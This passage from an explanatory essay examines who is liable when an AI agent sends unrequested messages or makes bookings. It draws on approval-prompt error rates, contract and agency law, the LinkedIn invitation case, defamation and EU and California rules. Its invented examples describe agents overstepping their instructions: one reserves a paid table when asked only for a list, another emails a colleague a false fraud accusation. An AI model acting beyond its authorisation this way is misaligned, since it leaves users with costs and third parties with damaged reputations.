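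Nobody in the standing-rules group refused the call in the bottom right corner of the table, so the formula correctly gives a prompt about it no value, however much harm the call might do. A low refusal rate like this is an argument against prompts, but not always for letting the agent act freely. The agent doesn't need to ask if people approve because they are happy with the call. But if they approve because they aren't reading the prompts, the harm is still there and the user needs some other protection, such as a list of permitted recipients.

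Small error rates also add up over many messages. If each message has a 1% chance of being unwanted, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among 100 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The refusal rates show how much a check would reduce this. The last two rows below are based on an invented figure of 90% and on the assumption that the user refuses flagged messages as often as people under automated review refused the post.

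| Check on each of 100 messages | Chance that at least one unwanted message goes out |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The user sees every message and refuses unwanted ones as often as the call | 59% |
| The user sees every message and refuses unwanted ones as often as the post | 19% |
| A model flags 90% of unwanted messages and the user decides | 31% |
| A model flags 90% of unwanted messages and the software blocks them | 10% |

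Approval prompts help a great deal with unrequested messages that look wrong, but hardly at all with those that look helpful. If the model chooses which messages need the user's approval, more unrequested messages get through than if the user reads every message carefully. But the user sees far fewer prompts, and few users may still be reading carefully after a hundred. Letting the model block messages itself stops the most unrequested ones, though this measure doesn't count the wanted messages it would block by mistake.

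Real errors probably aren't independent. An agent that takes "let everyone know" to include the whole office will do so every time the phrase comes up, so a user may have no trouble for weeks and then a dozen misdirected messages in an afternoon. This clustering makes any given hundred actions less likely to include an error than the formula suggests, but when errors do occur, there are more of them. A cluster is also easier to notice than a single stray message, and a user who spots the first misdirected message can add a rule before the agent sends the rest.

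## Who answers for what an agent sends

An unrequested message or booking that gets past every check may leave someone with a bill or a damaged reputation. The user who connected the account is the obvious person to hold responsible. Some would instead hold the company that built or runs the agent responsible, and others would divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the act.

Two invented cases help compare these views. In one, a user asks for a list of restaurants, and the agent reserves a table with the user's card. Nobody turns up, and the restaurant charges $100. In the other, a user asks the agent to tidy up a team's expense claims. The agent finds two taxi receipts from the same evening and emails a colleague, Dana, to say that Tom claimed for one ride twice. Tom took two taxis, but the email comes from the user's address and Dana believes it.

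### The user who connected the account

The best argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to give the agent access, could have limited it, and enjoy the time it saves. They are also the only people recipients can easily find. The restaurant has the user's name and card number, and Tom can see whose address the email came from. If users could disown anything their agents did, they would have less reason to limit them, and restaurants would have a reason to refuse all bookings from agents.

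AI companies' contracts hold users responsible for what their agents do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for the actions that dots take and the content they share on the user's behalf. Users must also provide suitable oversight, which includes reviewing communications. A separate clause on connected apps, which gives a restaurant reservation as its example, makes users "solely responsible for the actions you take". Under that wording, a user who had asked only for a list of restaurants could argue that they didn't make the booking. The clause on dots rules out that argument because it covers what the dot does.

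Anthropic likewise makes users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever its services do on their behalf. Its terms also warn that actions may not "operate as you intended", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Users therefore accept responsibility even for actions they did not want. Banks have begun to do something similar. JPMorgan holds clients liable for losses caused by their AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

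Such terms bind only the people who agreed to them. Tom never accepted OpenAI's, so they can't remove any claim he has against the company. They mainly affect whether the user can recover money from OpenAI afterwards. Consumer law may limit them too, since courts in the European Union can disregard an unfair standard term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate.

### How software can bind its user to a booking

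American lawmakers dealt with part of the restaurant case long before AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing it. Every US state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing, and a program can also form one with a person. A restaurant's booking site and a user's agent can therefore make a binding arrangement even if neither the restaurant's staff nor the user knows about it at the time.

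In their official comments, the drafters call an electronic agent a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. One of their examples is a computer that automatically orders goods when it receives certain information about stock.

An AI agent fits this example poorly. The owner of the stockroom computer decided in advance when it should order, whereas the restaurant user decided only that the agent should look. The restaurant could argue that using the agent showed the necessary intention, and the user could reply that it showed only an intention to search. The Act doesn't resolve this, because who is bound depends largely on other law. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and wrote that courts could then interpret the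 definition accordingly.

The Act's rule on errors gives the user little help. Someone who types "8 guests" instead of "4" on an automated booking site can get out of the booking if the site offered no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly and haven't benefited. But this rule covers only errors a person makes. When the electronic agent causes the error, the ordinary law of mistake usually applies. When only one party is mistaken, American courts generally let that party out of the contract if it didn't bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. The restaurant saw an ordinary reservation and had no reason to suspect a mistake. A user who mistypes may therefore be better protected than one whose agent misreads a request.

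#### If the agent were a person

Under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a human assistant has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the employer wants, based on what the employer has said and done. If an assistant books a restaurant table without actual authority, the employer may still be bound by apparent authority if something the employer said or did led the restaurant to reasonably believe that the assistant was allowed to book. Giving the assistant a company card and a booking account could be enough.

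An instruction to "find a table" probably doesn't give a human assistant actual authority to reserve one, although this depends on the household or office. Apparent authority is more likely, since the user connected the account and saved the card. The user can also ratify the booking afterwards. Someone who learns of the reservation and then eats there has adopted it and can't disown it later.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and courts don't recognise it as having the beliefs that actual authority requires. A human assistant who makes an unauthorised restaurant booking may have to compensate the restaurant personally, but an AI agent has no money to do so.

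A contract can be harder for the user to escape if the agent is treated as a tool rather than as an employee. An employer can sometimes escape a contract by showing that the employee lacked authority, while someone who uses a tool generally has to accept what it does. Under an optional rule in the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, a business can't rely on an automated action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the business should have known this. The rule would help a user whose agent made a booking for 400 guests, but not one whose agent booked an ordinary table for four.

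In most of the United States, it is settled law that software can form a contract without human review. Whether an unrequested reservation binds the user is less certain, but the user would probably have to pay the $100 fee if the restaurant disclosed it when the agent booked.

### The emails LinkedIn sent in its members' names

A useful precedent for unrequested messages is a lawsuit that didn't involve AI. In September 2013, LinkedIn users sued the company over emails it had sent to their contacts. New members who let LinkedIn import their Google contacts then saw a page headed "Why not invite some people?" All the contacts were ticked by default, 1,132 of them in the example the users gave the court. If the member clicked "Add to Network", LinkedIn sent each contact an invitation in the member's name.

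Anyone who hadn't joined after a week received a second invitation, and a third after another week. The nine users who brought the case said they could stop these reminders only by withdrawing each invitation individually, which could take hours. They wanted to represent LinkedIn users across the country.

In *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2014), Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, allowed part of the case to continue. She found that the users had consented to the first email, because a reasonable person would have understood the page showing how many contacts LinkedIn would invite, and the users had passed up three chances to opt out. But the page did not mention reminders. An earlier screen had also promised that LinkedIn would not "email anyone without your permission", which may have led users to expect just one invitation.

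LinkedIn argued that the reminders did no further harm because they were identical to the first email. Koh disagreed because only people who had ignored an invitation received another, and they might think the member was a spammer or couldn't take a hint. That could harm the member personally or professionally, and California's right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised use of their names, could cover that harm.

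Koh dismissed the other claims under two federal laws on intercepting and accessing communications, because the users had agreed to let LinkedIn collect the addresses. A claim under California's computer crime law also failed, since LinkedIn hadn't broken through any technical barrier. A user who has connected their own mailbox to an agent would have the same difficulties bringing these claims. Courthouse News reported that in a second order, in November 2014, Koh rejected LinkedIn's claim to immunity under the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for much of what other people post. She also dismissed a request for $750 in damages per member.

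LinkedIn agreed in 2015 to settle for $13 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided at trial whether the reminders were unlawful. Koh's 2014 orders assumed that the users' allegations were true.

Her reasoning about consent applies naturally to agents. A user who permits one message hasn't agreed to three, and a company's promises can narrow what the user agreed to. If a company tells users that its agent will ask before emailing anybody, a user can reasonably treat access to Gmail as access on that condition. The right-of-publicity claim would probably fail, though, unless the agent's email also promoted the product, because the defendant must have used somebody's name to its own advantage. LinkedIn had designed its reminders to attract new members, whereas an agent's invitation to dinner doesn't advertise the AI company.

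The users brought that case, not the people who received the emails. Someone in Tom's position needs a different kind of claim.

### The false accusation

Tom's natural claim is defamation. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to somebody else, and was at least negligent. One reader is enough, so an email to Dana can qualify. An accusation sent only to Tom would not have been defamatory, because nobody else would have read it.

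The user didn't write the email or know about it, so the dispute would be about whether the user was negligent. Letting an agent search expense claims and email colleagues without review might well be careless. The user could answer that they had asked it only to tidy the claims and had no warning that it would accuse anyone. If Dana handles expenses, many states would also protect an honest report to her about a matter that concerns them both, though possibly not a reckless one. Because this is office work, Tom might have a claim against the employer too. In England, he would have to show that the email caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, which may be difficult if Dana is the only reader and the user corrects it within an hour.

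The AI company is harder to hold liable. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an accused embezzler. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the story as fact, because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was untrue. It also found no negligence and no damages.

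That reasoning would help OpenAI less in Tom's case. The journalist knew he was using ChatGPT, whereas Dana received an ordinary email from a colleague and saw no warning. It is uncertain whether a court would treat the AI company as having made the statement. Koh's ruling on immunity suggests that a company can't always avoid responsibility for an email by putting a user's name on it, but it is only a prediction that courts would apply the ruling to text from an AI model.

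#### Spam and personal data

Spam law covers neither Tom's email nor a dinner invitation. The US CAN-SPAM Act applies to email whose main purpose is commercial, and recipients can't normally sue under it. European rules on unsolicited email also concern marketing. They could apply if an agent wrote to strangers to promote its user's business, however small, even without being told to. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to spam or mislead people with the agent.

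The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. A private email to friends will usually fall within that exemption, even if it reveals something about one of them, but a public post may not. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. An email about expense claims at work isn't a household matter either, so Tom might be able to claim compensation for distress under data protection law. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for a user's private activities, so the AI company would still have its own duties.

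### The company that built the agent

The best argument for holding companies responsible is that they choose the model, its default settings and the information on the approval screen. When an agent mistakes one receipt for another, its user sees a single error, but the company can find the pattern across millions of users and correct it for everyone. The company can also spread the cost of compensation over its subscriptions, whereas paying compensation for one false accusation could ruin a user.

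European politicians have argued over this view. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament about AI liability rules that the Commission had proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where people would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and doesn't give Tom a right to compensation.

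The charger comparison fits some failures better than others. An agent that books a table despite a setting that requires approval resembles a faulty charger. An agent that misinterprets two genuine receipts has made a mistake a human assistant might make, and the company could not have known about Tom's second taxi. If companies had to pay for every such mistake, they might remove the agent's ability to send messages, or ask for approval so often that users stopped reading the requests.

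Another difficulty is assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist in the European Parliament, about this problem in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In Tom's case, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent, and a third supplied the connector to the mailbox.

#### What California changed

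A company might also argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

California has ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill was a response to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. The law's wording is broad enough to also cover an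 agent's email about taxi receipts.

The rule applies to users as well as companies, so neither can use "my agent did it by itself" as a defence. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The rule doesn't make users or companies automatically liable. Tom still has to prove his claim, and defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

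#### Why the new European rules miss reputations

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, looks more promising for Tom at first. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems that run in the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and can't avoid liability just by printing a warning. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

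But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. The directive doesn't cover damage to a reputation or a restaurant's cancellation fee. Tom could have a claim if the accusation caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but he would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

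The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover some home-made agents. National governments have to write the directive into their own law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The delay makes little difference for most unrequested messages and bookings, because the directive wouldn't compensate the resulting losses.

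### Whoever could have prevented it

Dividing responsibility by who could have prevented the act avoids having to choose between the user and the company in advance. American negligence law already uses a version of this idea. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if a precaution would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the notation used earlier for approval prompts, someone who could have taken a precaution at cost $B$ was careless not to if

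$$B < p\,d\,L.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an email is harmful, $d$ the chance that the precaution catches it, and $L$ the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one email in 100,000 contains a false accusation, that each such email does $5,000 of damage, and that the user and an automated review would each catch half of them. Checking an email then prevents 2.5 cents of expected harm. The user isn't careless for leaving it unread if reading it costs 8 cents of their time, but the company should review it automatically if it can do so for half a cent.

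The answer changes if the review flags the email and asks the user to approve it. Suppose one flagged email in 20 contains a false accusation. Reading a flagged email then prevents $125 of expected harm for the same 8 cents, so a user who clicks "Allow" without reading it is plainly careless.

Responsibility would then depend on details such as these:

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it |
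|---|---|
| The agent booked although the user had set it to ask first | The company |
| The user switched off approval and told the agent to "sort dinner out" | The user |
| The approval screen read "Send update to Dana?" and hid the accusation | The company |
| The screen showed the whole accusation and the user allowed it | The user |
| The company allowed unreviewed email by default, and the user ignored an earlier false accusation | Both |

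The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws applied the same principle in one narrow rule. If two parties to a transaction agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effects of an error that the other would have caught by following it. The drafters explained that the party that skipped the procedure was in the best position to avoid the problem. California's law on AI also allows for this approach, since defendants can still present evidence of other people's fault.

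Its main weakness is that somebody has to work out what happened. Press accounts did not establish whether the South Korean user had approved Gemini's text, or whether Matt Robb had approved the visit from Muse's buyer. The company usually holds the best records, and Tom has none of them. In the cases it covers, the European directive sensibly lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Extending that rule to damaged reputations would help people like Tom more than another clause in a user agreement.

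Tom also shouldn't have to work out each party's share before anybody pays him. Courts can make each responsible party liable for the full amount and let them settle their shares afterwards, as the directive allows when several companies are liable. A user could then end up paying for a company's mistake if the company's terms prevent the user from recovering the money. A fair version would therefore also have to limit the liability that companies can shift to users by contract, at least when the agent ignored a setting the user had chosen.

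The user can tell Dana within minutes that the accusation was false and that an agent sent it, even though lawyers might take a year to agree on who was careless. A user who learns of the error and doesn't correct it is harder to excuse, whoever was at fault for the original email.
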